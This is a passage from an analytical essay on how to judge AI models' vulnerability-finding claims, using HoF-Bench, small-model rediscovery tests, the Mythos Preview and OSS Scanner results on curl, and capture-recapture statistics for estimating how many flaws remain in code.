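
| Ability *θ* | Flaws in the code |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 easy |
| 2 | 100 easy, 100 hard |
| 4 | 200 hard |

The odds of success on any given flaw are about 55 times as high for the searcher in the last row as for the searcher in the first.

A much better model can even find almost the same number of flaws in a particular project as its predecessor. This can happen when a test has no questions in the range where the model improved, which Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) call a coverage gap in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. If a codebase had 100 flaws at *b* = −3 and 100 at *b* = 7, a model whose ability rose from 1 to 3 would go from about 98 findings to about 102. The same two-point rise added 48 findings in the first example.

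Estimating *b* requires a table of successes and failures, with a row for each model and a column for each flaw. Sun and colleagues point out that the failure rate alone isn't enough, because a flaw that three strong models miss is probably harder than one that three weak models miss. The models therefore need to cover a wide range of ability. For most of their benchmarks, Sun and colleagues used 12 models, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, with up to 32 attempts at each question. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a study of public CVEs, ran 50 models ten times on each of 50 flaws, for 25,000 trials.

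A developer's list of findings contains only the successes from one row of that table. A strong model that found hard flaws and a weak model that found easy ones would both produce a list of successes, so no statistical method can recover *b* from it.

The table can have gaps as long as its rows overlap. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulates a poor security product tested only on the three easiest of six attacks, and a good one tested on the third easiest and the three hardest. Simple averages are misleading because the two products faced attacks of different difficulty, but item response theory can correct for this by using the shared attack and the results of other products. The Firefox and curl results could be put on one scale in the same way if several systems had searched both projects and there were a record of which flaws each system found and missed.

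### HoF-Bench

Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) compiled such a table in *HoF-Bench* for vulnerabilities that AISLE's commercial AI analyser had discovered in real software. The analyser had been credited with more than 280 CVEs by July 2026. The researchers took 95 of them from eight projects, including OpenSSL, curl and the medical-records program OpenEMR. They used a version of each project that still contained the flaws and tested whether much weaker models could find them again.

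The test covered ten models, five with open weights and five small commercial ones. All ran in the same minimal analyser, which asked the model for vulnerabilities and then put each finding through three rounds of review and a final decision. The analyser could also write a short briefing on the code before asking. Each model made four passes over every flaw with the briefing and four without.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws (68%) in four passes. The weakest, Mistral Small 4, found 38 at best. With the briefing, every model found 21 of the flaws and no model found 11. Ten flaws escaped all 80 attempts, counting the passes without a briefing as well. The projects' languages made a large difference:

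| Language | Flaws | Found by the median model | Found by the best model | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 19.5 | 24 | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 16.5 | 19 | 2 |
| C | 45 | 14 | 28 | 9 |

Flaws were harder to find in C programs than in web applications, only partly because the two tend to have different kinds of flaw. When the flaw was in checking who a user is or what the user may do, an average of 8.1 models found each one in JavaScript, 5.8 in PHP and 3.0 in C. Flaws were also harder to find in larger source files. Simecek and colleagues speculate that the evidence of a flaw in a C program is often spread over many function calls, some outside the files the model sees.

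The 21 flaws that every model found undermine the fourth premise most. They are real CVEs in real projects and would add 21 to anyone's count, but finding them hardly distinguishes one model from another. Finding the 11 that all ten models missed would be much better evidence of ability. A model that found 30 of the 95 flaws could be weaker or stronger than all ten, depending on which 30 it found.

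The analyser told each model which files to examine, between one and seven per flaw, with a median total of 911 lines, so the 68% is not an estimate of how many flaws a cheap model would find on its own. The sample of 95 also leaves out flaws that AI systems tend to miss, because an AI system had already found every flaw in it.

A finding counted as a rediscovery only if it identified the same code path, cause, attack condition and harm. Naming the right file or type of flaw was not enough. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged the reports without knowing which model had written them, and no human audited its decisions. Terra comes from the same company as at least three of the tested models, including the winner, so it may have favoured a familiar style of report. However, DeepSeek V4 Flash, from another developer, was credited with only three fewer flaws than the winner.

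The test can't measure the false positive rate. Every task contained a known flaw, and nobody checked whether findings that didn't match it were mistakes or other real vulnerabilities. With the briefing, models produced an average of 4.1 distinct findings for each flaw they rediscovered. A limit of five raw findings per pass kept them from scoring well by reporting everything.

All 95 flaws were public, so the models may have read about some of them in training. Comparing the models' results on flaws published before and after each one's training cutoff would suggest how much this helped. All the researchers worked for or with AISLE, which sells an AI analyser and argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. They acknowledge the conflict of interest and have released the dataset and raw results, so outsiders can at least rescore the reports.

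Simecek and colleagues also fitted a version of item response theory to their results. One model's repeated passes on the same flaw agreed more often than independent attempts would. A model that misses a flaw once is therefore more likely to miss it again than its ability and the flaw's difficulty alone would suggest, and extra passes by the same model find fewer new flaws than the simple discovery curve suggests. Passes by different models gained more. Twelve passes shared among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes of Luna found 65 for $128.

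### Recognising a flaw and searching for one

HoF-Bench grew out of Fort's April test, which many sceptics cited after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fort accepted that Mythos was probably outstanding, but argued that Anthropic had overstated how exclusive its abilities were. Schneier (2026) went further in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, writing that a smaller, cheaper model needed more scaffolding but was "just as good". A former penetration tester reports in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that Schneier apparently advises AISLE.

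Fort gave eight cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function, told them it handled credentials from the network, and asked for a security assessment. All eight found the overflow in a single reply without tools. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. On the OpenBSD function, GPT-OSS-120b worked out the full chain and Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code robust.

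The obvious objection is that selecting the function for the models removed most of the difficulty. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos*, a forum discussion of the test, compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw. The OpenBSD prompt also included a hint to consider how the comparisons behave when the numbers wrap round. In Semgrep's test, which had no such hint, several models regularly found two of the three parts of the explanation, and the part they usually missed appears to be the wraparound.

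Correct answers on faulty code also mean little if a model gives the same answer on sound code. After a reader raised this, Fort tested six of the models on the FreeBSD function before and after the repair, three times on each version. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the old version, but also reported a vulnerability in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired one. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Fort takes this as evidence that a good system must check a model's output, and describes his results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

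To measure how much the choice of function matters, Semgrep gave each model either the whole file or only the faulty function, with a plain request to find the vulnerability. This table shows how many of eight runs put the right function first and got at least part of the flaw right. It leaves out DeepSeek R1 because Semgrep's text and detailed results for that model don't match.

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function |
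|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

For FreeBSD, the total rises from 2 of 32 runs to 31 of 32. Most of the difficulty for these models was picking out one function from a 1,653-line file, and even that file is a tiny part of an operating system. Semgrep's summary, that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints", is too strong, because models could find the FreeBSD flaw when given only the function. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools too, and one of its conclusions is that conventional scanning should select the code a model reads.

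Fort answered the objection a week after his first post with a simple scanner called nano-analyzer. It writes a briefing on each file, searches the file with prompts that include examples of common memory errors, and reviews the findings several times. Six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the whole file, and wrongly reported it in only one of 18 runs on the repaired file. The stronger models Semgrep tested had mostly failed on the same file with a plain prompt. A flaw's difficulty therefore also depends on the harness, and any estimate of *b* holds only for the kind of search that produced it.

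He then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort and his colleagues examined the 30 to 40 top-ranked findings and reported several real bugs, including the 26-year-old one. Model fees for all of this work, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known flaws, came to under $100.

The scan is good evidence that cheap models can find new bugs in a large, mature codebase without a person choosing the code. It doesn't establish that they would have found the two showcased flaws that way. Fort argues that the scanner treats every file separately, so if it detects a flaw in one file, it would also detect that flaw when scanning the whole directory. But that detection would be one of hundreds, and people looked at only the top few dozen. If a scanner raised a false alarm on 1% of 35,000 files,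 it would produce 350 false alarms. A cheap model needs to detect the flaw and also rank it above most of those.

The OpenBSD flaw remains the better evidence of Mythos Preview's capability. Fort's second post doesn't report finding it again, but OpenBSD had already fixed it by then, so a scan of the current version couldn't have found it. He also says that some of the OpenSSL flaws AISLE's full system had discovered were too hard for every model he tried in the simple scanner. AISLE's tests therefore suggest that many models can recognise a simple memory error, but that they still differ in their ability to find subtler flaws.

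### Rediscovery by weaker systems

The best test of how hard a finding was is whether weaker systems can find it under the same conditions. Age, severity and the other signs only provide a basis for guessing what other searchers would have found, while a new search tests this directly. It also records the failed attempts needed to estimate difficulty with item response theory.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) came closer to this than Fort or Semgrep. It gave each model the files containing six bugs linked to Mythos Preview, with the same prompt, tools, checking stage and marking scheme, and three attempts per bug. GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts and an FFmpeg flaw in two. Claude Opus 4.7 found only the FreeBSD flaw, once. These results suggest that at least some of the six bugs were hard for other strong models, and again that the FreeBSD flaw was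 among the easier ones. The conditions still differed from those of the original search. The models knew which file to examine, which made the task easier, but they had read-only tools, while Mythos Preview could run the program to test its guesses.

Three attempts are also very few. A model with a 63% chance of finding a flaw would still miss it three times in a row about one time in 20. Opus 4.6 missed the flaw in all eight attempts on the whole OpenBSD file, but a model with a 31% chance per attempt would also do that about one time in 20. Concluding that a model cannot find a flaw requires many more runs.

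Researchers should also rerun the stronger model, because it would miss some of the flaws it happened to find the first time. In HoF-Bench, a single pass found on average only 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four passes. Suppose a new model reports 200 confirmed findings, and fresh searches find 140 of them with the new model and 60 with an older one. The fair comparison is 140 with 60, because comparing 200 with 60 counts the new model's luck as ability. This comparison still leaves out flaws that only the older model can find, because the list contains only the new model's findings.

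Anthropic could run this test on its own best example, the OpenBSD flaw. Opus 4.6 came out before anyone published the flaw, so it can't have learned the answer in training. Anthropic would need to give it the unpatched version of OpenBSD, the same simple harness and the thousand runs that Mythos Preview had, and then publish how often each model found the flaw. The thousand runs cost just under $20,000 the first time.

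## Prior scrutiny and the case of curl

Developers rarely rerun older models on the flaws a new one has found, so readers usually have to use the code's history to judge how hard those flaws were to find. The fifth premise is that others had already searched the code well. If they had, one flaw found there can be stronger evidence of capability than fifty found in a neglected project.

Suppose a codebase contains five hard flaws, and a weaker model has a 1% chance of finding each one in a single search, while a stronger model has a 20% chance. If nobody has searched the code before, it also contains 50 easy flaws that either model would find. The weaker model will report about 50 flaws and the stronger one about 51. Nobody knows in advance how many easy flaws there are, so the total doesn't indicate which model did the search. If earlier searchers have removed the easy flaws, the stronger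 model has a 41% chance of finding exactly one flaw and the weaker model a 5% chance, so a single finding favours the stronger model by more than eight to one.

That result depends on only five flaws being left. If 32 were left, all equally hard to find, the stronger model would find about six on average. It would find exactly one in only 0.6% of searches, compared with 23% for the weaker model, so finding exactly one would favour the weaker model by 37 to one. To interpret a low count, we therefore need to know how many flaws remain, as well as that many people have searched the code.

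### The scan of May 2026

Outsiders can partly find this out for curl. The project publishes machine-readable data on each of its vulnerabilities, including the versions affected and usually the finder.

According to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was still complaining in early 2026 about the many bad AI-written reports he had seen. By May he considered AI analysers significantly better at finding flaws than any traditional tool, so his doubts about Mythos Preview didn't come from a general dislike of AI.

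*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* reports that AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl in the eight to ten months before the scan. Most of this work used systems from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI. Stenberg estimates that a dozen or more of these bugs were vulnerabilities that received CVEs.

Stenberg had accepted an offer of direct access to Mythos Preview but never received it. Someone who had access ran the scan for him, and he received the report on 6 May. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code in the two directories that hold curl's command-line tool and the library that other programs use. Several AI agents read files in parallel, and the main session then checked each suspected flaw against the source code. The report listed five vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one, which it rated low severity. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly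 any false alarms. The scan found no memory errors that counted as vulnerabilities.

Stenberg concluded that the publicity had been "primarily marketing", since he saw no sign that "this setup" was a clear advance on earlier tools.

The scan report gave a different explanation. It described curl as one of the most heavily fuzzed and audited C projects in existence, and a finding in its most used parts as unlikely. It also listed defensive practices in the code, such as size limits on buffers and server responses, that rule out whole classes of error. If this is right, even an excellent searcher would have found very little. Stenberg partly agreed, because he thought earlier tools had already found the easier bugs.

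If curl had almost no vulnerabilities left in May, later searchers should have found few in the same code, but if the scan was an ordinary one, they should have kept finding flaws that it had missed.

### What later searchers found in the same code

curl's maintainers fixed 49 vulnerabilities in the next three releases. The most serious was in the October release, which they brought forward by a few weeks because of it. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, gave it a high rating, which the project had used only twice since 2021.

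The scan used a recent copy of the code, and version 8.20.0 had come out a week before the report arrived. Any flaw in that version was therefore almost certainly in the scanned code too.

| Release | Date in 2026 | Vulnerabilities fixed | Already in version 8.20.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 18 | 18 |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 9 | at least 6 |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 22 | at least 8 |
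| Total | | 49 | at least 32 |

The June figure comes from curl's list for version 8.20.0. For September, curl lists five flaws that were already in version 7.78.0 and remained until 8.21.0, and Debian's *CVE-2026-13608* traces a sixth to version 7.82.0. The eight October flaws come from curl's list for version 8.8.0. The lists for older versions omit flaws introduced after those versions, so the true total is probably higher than 32.

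Stenberg had said that the fix for the flaw from the Mythos scan would come with version 8.21.0, so it should be one of the 18. The scan's recall, measured against the flaws known by mid-October, is therefore between

$$\frac{1}{49} \approx 2.0\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{32} \approx 3.1\%$$

The lower figure is based on the assumption that all 49 flaws were in the scanned code, and the upper figure includes only those recorded in the lists as being there. Checking the first version affected by each flaw would give an exact figure.

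The recall could be somewhat higher if the maintainers later reclassified some of the twenty or so ordinary bugs in the scan report as vulnerabilities. If they reclassified three, the recall would be at most 4 in 32, or 12.5%. Stenberg published the full report in July, so outsiders can compare it with the later advisories. A few of the June flaws might also have been fixed in the days between version 8.20.0 and the scan, which would slightly reduce the number the model could have found. But 49 includes only the flaws that people have found, and the total was almost certainly larger.

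### Testing the two explanations

curl's maturity can't explain the May result by itself. Seven weeks after Stenberg received the report, the June release fixed 17 other vulnerabilities that had been in the same code. The scan had not simply skipped the relevant parts, either. The report listed connection reuse, all authentication mechanisms and the certificate checks among the areas it covered, and later searchers found flaws in all three. For example, curl could send one server the login details meant for another, and could reuse a connection after the user had changed the private key that was supposed to protect it.

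The scan had found no memory errors, but at least six of the later flaws were of that kind. One was in the code for WebSockets, a protocol for continuous two-way connections. After a blocked attempt to send data, the encryption library GnuTLS can report that it sent more bytes than curl gave it. curl used that number without checking it and could then send the server data from memory beyond its own buffer.

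In May, Stenberg wrote that the scan had "correctly" found no problems in the core of HTTP/1, TLS encryption and URL parsing. One of the September flaws was in the TLS code. When a user told curl to accept only a particular public key, curl could still accept a connection from a server that presented no certificate. The flaw affected only users who had turned off the normal certificate checks, so it is hardly serious in everyday use, but it had been there since version 7.45.0.

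AI tools could find these flaws. curl credits four of the June flaws to Joshua Rogers of AISLE, and AISLE researchers also found at least three of the September flaws and six of the October ones. AISLE alone therefore found at least 13 flaws in the scanned code, compared with one from the Mythos scan. Others who found flaws included Microsoft's Autonomous Code Security team and a group called AntAISecurityLab. In the autumn, Stenberg wrote that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent.

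If Mythos Preview had a 20% chance of finding each flaw in a single search, like the stronger model in the example at the start of this section, the scan's result would count against it, because the code had at least 32 flaws. But we don't know what chance this scan had. Its length and cost are not public. Its final checks consisted of reading the source code, whereas Carlini and colleagues let the model run programs to test its guesses. Stenberg also inferred from the lack of false alarms that the scan had used a high threshold of certainty, which would have removed some real flaws too. AISLE's researchers, by contrast, had months to search and could try again after each release.

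The record therefore supports Stenberg's claim about "this setup" well, and better than it supports the claim that curl had little left to find. It does not show that the model itself was no better than its rivals, and one of the October findings is slight evidence that it was better. curl credits the WebSocket flaw to Anthropic and "Luna with Claude", so a search with one of Anthropic's models later found a flaw that the May scan had missed, though the credit doesn't identify the model.

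### Anthropic's scanner in November

A second search by Anthropic gives further evidence. A curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, the company's free scanning service, at the end of October. On 5 November the maintainers received an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which the scanner rated one medium and 44 low. It also contained 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts on the 45:

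| Maintainers' verdict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all rated low | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong report described the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. VulnCheck's earlier count of 19 rejections among 34 reports appears to date from before the maintainers had finished reviewing them. Stenberg had filed the reports over several days to ease the impact on his team.

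The maintainers counted a real problem in 41 of the 45 reports (91%), close to the share that outside firms judged valid on Anthropic's dashboard. But only 11% of the reports described vulnerabilities. In other reports to curl earlier in 2026, the share of ordinary bugs had averaged about 43%. Stenberg considered the quality of the reports high but thought the scanner labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. He called the flaws trivial and wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if this continued.

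Even so, Anthropic's scanner found five vulnerabilities that the maintainers confirmed, compared with one in the May scan, even though they had fixed 49 since then and had become stricter about what they accepted. That would be surprising if the May scan had found nearly all the vulnerabilities in the code. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's models had improved, because the scanner may have made many more runs, and Stenberg didn't think the company had officially said which model it used. Some of the five flaws may also be in code written after May, as curl merges around ten changes a day.

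### Measuring prior scrutiny

Before May, the evidence of how well others had searched curl included its size, years of fuzzing, paid audits, list of CVEs and recent AI scans. The later record shows that most of these were poor indicators of what vulnerabilities remained.

The simplest adjustment is to divide the number of findings by the size of the codebase. The May scan produced one confirmed vulnerability in 178,000 lines, or 0.006 per thousand lines. By October, people knew of at least 32 in practically the same code, or 0.18 per thousand lines. The density rose by a factor of 32 because people had searched more, so findings per thousand lines correct for a project's size but not for how thoroughly it has been searched.

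Years of fuzzing mainly reveal flaws that make a program crash or hang. Of the 18 June vulnerabilities, three were memory errors and two let a server exhaust curl's memory or keep curl busy. The other 13 exposed data to the wrong party, or made curl trust or reuse something it shouldn't have. A fuzzer won't detect that a password went to the wrong server, for example, unless someone has written a check for that particular mistake.

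Audits have a different weakness because they cover only the code that exists at the time. Half of the 18 June flaws first appeared in version 8.8.0, from May 2024, or later. The high-rated October flaw is not on curl's list for version 8.8.0, so it probably entered the code after that. An audit from 2022 couldn't have found any of these. Any measure of prior scrutiny therefore has to account for the age of each part of the code, since a famous project can have thousands of lines that few people have studied. Old code can also contain undetected flaws. One of the June flaws, the connection reuse error involving private keys, had been in curl since version 7.7, released in 2001.

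The number of past CVEs is harder to interpret. The curl project had published 188 by the time of the May scan. This could mean that searchers had removed many flaws, that the code had many to begin with, or that the maintainers were unusually willing to issue CVEs. By November 2026, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, some of which were among the 188. Three decades of work had plainly left many flaws still to be found.

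Past CVEs also help people find new ones. Stenberg describes "an army of AI-using researchers" who feed each new set of fixes to their models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the repairs. The September flaws resemble the June ones. In June the maintainers fixed a flaw that let a website set a cookie for a whole group of unrelated sites, and another followed in September. Two more September flaws involved reusing the wrong connection, as did three from June. This fits Stenberg's description, although similar flaws could also turn up independently.

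These hints make the retrospective recall a somewhat unfair measure of the May scan, because later searchers could learn from the June fixes. The scan did have earlier fixes to work from, though. According to the report, it used curl's own vulnerability data to look for variants of known flaws.

Recent AI scans are the most useful sign of the five. The earlier AI tools searched the same code in much the same way as Mythos Preview, so the resulting fixes would have removed many of the flaws it was most likely to find. But at least 32 vulnerabilities remained after scans with three AI tools and hundreds of fixes, so an earlier AI scan doesn't show that few vulnerabilities remain. It would help to know which model and harness each scan used, which version of the code it covered, and how many runs it included.

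Researchers could measure the effect of scrutiny directly by running Mythos Preview on the version of curl from before those AI scans. If it found most of the vulnerabilities that the earlier tools had found, plus some of those found later, prior scrutiny would explain its low count in May. The fixes are now public, so the researchers would have to make sure they weren't in the model's training data.

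### What the maintainers decide

Some changes in curl's count were due to the maintainers' schedule rather than the code or the searchers. The maintainers stopped handling vulnerability reports for all of July. They posted a notice on HackerOne asking people to come back in August, and Stenberg ignored the one report that reached his private address. A monthly chart of newly confirmed vulnerabilities would show none for July. Reports hardly slowed at a few other projects that did not pause and whose security teams include Stenberg. He expected some people to save their curl findings for August, so the September and October totals may include flaws that would otherwise have counted towards July.

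In the autumn the maintainers began to classify more reports as ordinary bugs, rather than low-rated vulnerabilities, when the problem is too unlikely to harm anyone. Stenberg complains of reports in which an AI model has put together a sequence of options that no real application would use, or has found a fault that any programmer would notice at once because it happens every time. The maintainers have discussed dismissing low-rated vulnerabilities altogether, but they can't, because people can appeal under the CVE system and another organisation would then issue the identifier.

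The stricter rule affects the November count. If the maintainers had accepted nine of the 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities under their old standard, they would have confirmed 14 vulnerabilities instead of five from the same reports. Nobody has judged the 36 by the old standard, so we don't know the difference. Researchers who want to compare May with November should have the same people judge both sets of reports by one written definition.

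Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in its public issue tracker, where anyone can follow the assessment, dispute it or help with the repair. Stenberg hopes that more people will spot related mistakes before a release, which could mean more flaws are found early and fewer afterwards. The change also widens the gap between the confirmed and published totals, because a flaw can be public in the tracker for weeks before its CVE record appears.

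Even the total for one release depends on what counts as curl. Stenberg (2026), in *[SECURITY ADVISORIES] curl 8.22.0*, announced ten vulnerabilities in September, but one was in wcurl, a small companion tool, which leaves nine in curl itself. Severity ratings can vary far more. The curl project rates one of the June flaws, a password leak, as low. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8926* gives it 4.8 out of 10 on the standard CVSS scale but also shows a score of 9.1, which is classed as critical, from the CVE list's website. Red Hat assumed that an attack would be complex and would need some action by the user, while the other score was calculated without either assumption. A count of critical vulnerabilities could therefore include or omit this flaw depending on which score is used.

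### Comparing curl with a less examined project

Stenberg expects any project that has never used AI analysers to find a huge number of flaws when it starts using them, whether with Mythos Preview or many other models. Comparing such a project's first total with curl's single finding would be misleading, because curl had already been searched several times. The problem is milder when comparing curl with Firefox, where Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities, because Opus 4.6 had already searched the Firefox code. However, Mozilla also had a specialised harness and a large staff.

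Retrospective recall is the share of a project's known vulnerabilities that a model found. It can mislead badly as a way to correct for the difference between projects, because it is higher when fewer people examine the code after the model's scan. Suppose a model finds 50 vulnerabilities in an obscure library, and over the next six months the few people who look at the library find ten more. The model's recall appears to be 83%. The corresponding figure for curl is about 3%, but curl's maintainers received hundreds of reports after the scan. If the library had received as much attention, people might have found 200 more flaws instead of ten, and the model's recall would have been 20%.

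Comparisons within one project are safer. Researchers can compare two models on the same version of curl, with equal budgets and the same reviewers, then repeat the comparison on a less examined library. The ratio of the two models' counts in each project is more informative than either count alone. In the less examined library, the ratio may be close to one because both models find the same easy flaws. In curl, the better model should have a larger relative advantage if earlier searchers removed most of the easy flaws.

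But heavily examined code yields few findings, so the results are noisy. Suppose a new model finds four vulnerabilities in curl and an older one finds one, with no overlap. If the two models were equally capable and each finding was equally likely to come from either, the new model would get at least four of the five about 19% of the time. A combined result of 40 to 10 across ten well-examined projects would be much stronger evidence, because under the same assumptions the new model would get at least 40 of the 50 only about once in 80,000 tries.

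## Overlap between searchers and the number of flaws that remain

The meaning of a count depends on how many flaws the code contained, which nobody knows for curl, Firefox or any other large project. Bruce Schneier asked in *The Atlantic* in 2014 whether vulnerabilities in software are sparse or dense. The security researcher Geer (2015) explains in *The Undiscovered* that fixing one vulnerability is a real improvement if a program has six, but makes no detectable difference if it has six thousand. Geer suggested borrowing a method that biologists use to count animals, in which two people search independently and the number of finds they share indicates how many flaws both have missed.

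The method can also help show whether a high count reflects a strong searcher or code with many vulnerabilities. Suppose a model finds 200 vulnerabilities in a codebase and an independent team finds 100 in the same version. If 80 of the team's 100 are also on the model's list, the model probably found about 80% of what was there, and the code held about 250 vulnerabilities. If the lists share only five, the model probably found about 5% of roughly 4,000.

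### Counting frogs

In Geer's example, a biologist catches 41 frogs in a pond, puts bands on them and lets them go. A week later she catches 62 frogs, and six have bands. If the second catch is typical of the pond, the share of banded frogs in it should equal the share in the whole pond. With *n*₁ frogs in the first catch, *n*₂ in the second, *m* in both and *N* in the pond:

$$\frac{m}{n_2} = \frac{n_1}{N} \quad\text{so}\quad N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{41 \times 62}{6} \approx 424$$

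This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. For small samples, Geer recommends adding one to each of the three numbers and subtracting one from the result, which gives 377. Both figures are rough because there are only six shared frogs. The standard error is about 115, so the pond could plausibly hold between 150 and 600 frogs.

The same numbers can be used to estimate what share of the pond's frogs each catch took. The second catch included six of the 41 banded frogs, so it took about 15% of the frogs in the pond. In software, *m*/*n*₁ is the share of the first searcher's findings that the second searcher also found, and it estimates the second searcher's recall.

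Geer lists the method's assumptions about frogs. Each has a counterpart in software, where researchers must also recognise when two differently worded reports describe the same flaw.

| Assumption | How it fails in software | Effect on the estimated stock |
|---|---|---|
| The population stays the same between catches | Maintainers fix some of the first searcher's flaws before the second search | Too high |
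| Marking an animal doesn't affect whether someone catches it again | An advisory or a rumour leads the second searcher to the same flaw | Too low |
| Every animal is equally easy to catch | Some flaws are much easier to find than others | Usually too low |
| Marked animals mix with the rest | The searchers examine different files or look for different kinds of flaw | Too high |
| Nobody overlooks a mark | Reviewers don't notice that two reports describe one flaw | Too high |

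A few matching mistakes can change the estimate a lot. If two of the six banded frogs had lost their bands, the estimate would have risen from 424 to 636.

### When some flaws are easier to find

The most damaging assumption is that all flaws are equally easy to find. The blog Healthcare Economist illustrates the problem with birds. If fat, old birds are easier to catch, the same ones are caught in both samples, and the population estimate is too low.

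Suppose a codebase has 10 easy flaws and 90 hard ones, and a searcher has a 90% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. Two independent searchers each find 13.5 flaws on average, of which nine are easy. They share about 8.3, nearly all of them easy. The estimated total is 13.5 × 13.5 / 8.3, or about 22, although the codebase has 100 flaws. Each searcher's recall therefore appears to be 62%, when it is actually 13.5%.

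Write *p* and *q* for the two searchers' chances of finding a particular flaw, and *S* for the true stock. With a bar for the average over all flaws, the estimate comes out at roughly

$$\hat{N} \approx S \cdot \frac{\bar{p}\,\bar{q}}{\overline{pq}}$$

If both searchers do well on the same flaws, they share more finds than they would if their searches were independent, and the estimate of the total is too low. If one is good at memory errors and the other at logic flaws, the estimate is too high. For example, if there are 50 flaws of each kind and each searcher finds 60% of its speciality and 5% of the rest, they find 32.5 flaws each on average and share three. The estimate is then about 350 flaws, although there are only 100.

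Geer describes a remedy from a 1993 paper on design reviews by Vander Wiel and Votta. They suggested sorting faults into groups of similar difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group, provided that every group included some faults found by more than one reviewer. In the example above, this gives exactly the right expected answer, 10 easy flaws and 90 hard ones. But the two searchers find a hard flaw in common only about one time in five. The rest of the time, *m* is zero for the hard group and the formula gives no estimate.

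The bias is worse when the searchers are AI models with similar training. They have learned from much of the same public code and write-ups of old vulnerabilities, so they are likely to recognise the same patterns and miss the same unfamiliar ones. Suppose two such models each still find 4.5 of the 90 hard flaws on average, but can only find the same ten, with a 45% chance for each flaw. Their average counts don't change, but they now share about 10 findings instead of 8.3, and the estimate falls from 22 to 18. Neither model can find the other 80 hard flaws, and this can't be detected from their results.

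The HoF-Bench experiment by Simecek and colleagues suggests that different models tend to find the same flaws. The best model found 68% of 95 known flaws. If ten models had each independently found flaws at that rate, about two flaws would have been found by all ten. The actual number was 21. Ten independent models with a recall of only 40% would together have missed fewer than one flaw, but these ten missed 11. Some flaws are easier than others for anyone to find, so the figures don't isolate the effect of shared training.

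### Flaws that turned up only once

With more than two searches, the number of flaws that turned up only once gives better information about the unseen ones. Let *f*₁ be the number of flaws found by exactly one searcher, *f*₂ the number found by exactly two, *D* the number of distinct flaws found by anyone, and *k* the number of searchers. The statistician Anne Chao's estimate of the stock is

$$\hat{S} = D + \frac{k-1}{k} \cdot \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

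Chao's formula largely ignores flaws that everyone finds, because they reveal little about flaws that nobody has found. If five independent searchers examine the codebase with 10 easy flaws and 90 hard ones, they find about 30 distinct flaws. About 18 turn up once and two turn up twice, so the formula estimates a total of roughly 97. With only two searchers who find the same number of flaws, it offers no benefit because it gives the same result as Lincoln–Petersen.

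The estimate is unstable when *f*₂, the number of flaws found twice, is small. If *f*₂ had been four instead of two, the estimate would have been about 62 instead of 97. The estimate is also best read as a minimum, because adding 500 flaws that each searcher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding would raise it only to about 99.

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, predicts only how likely the next finding is to be new. It divides *f*₁ by the total number of findings, counting repeats. The five searchers report about 67 findings in all, so about 27% of a sixth searcher's findings should be new. The true figure in this example is 26%.

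Böhme's *STADS* applies both ideas to fuzzing. Each test input counts as one observation, and each program branch it reaches, or each bug, counts as a species. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next input will show something new. If a long run has found no vulnerability, this estimate is an approximate upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal one. Böhme found that the estimators performed well even for AFL, a fuzzer that doesn't sample at random because it chooses new inputs partly from what earlier ones reached.

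Anyone who applies these formulas to AI findings must first remove the false ones. An invented flaw often appears in only one run, which increases *f*₁, and Chao's formula squares that number. For example, counting every one-off report in Snyk's test of repeated scans as a real flaw could produce a huge estimate, because some of those reports were mistakes. Even if every finding is real, the results of repeated runs of one model can only be used to estimate how many flaws that model can find, which may be far fewer than the code contains.

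The many duplicates in Anthropic's ledger suggest that its models often return to the same flaw. If Anthropic published how many confirmed flaws had turned up once, twice or more often, and how many times each project was searched, outsiders could estimate how close its models were to running out of flaws they can find.

### Estimates from shrinking catches

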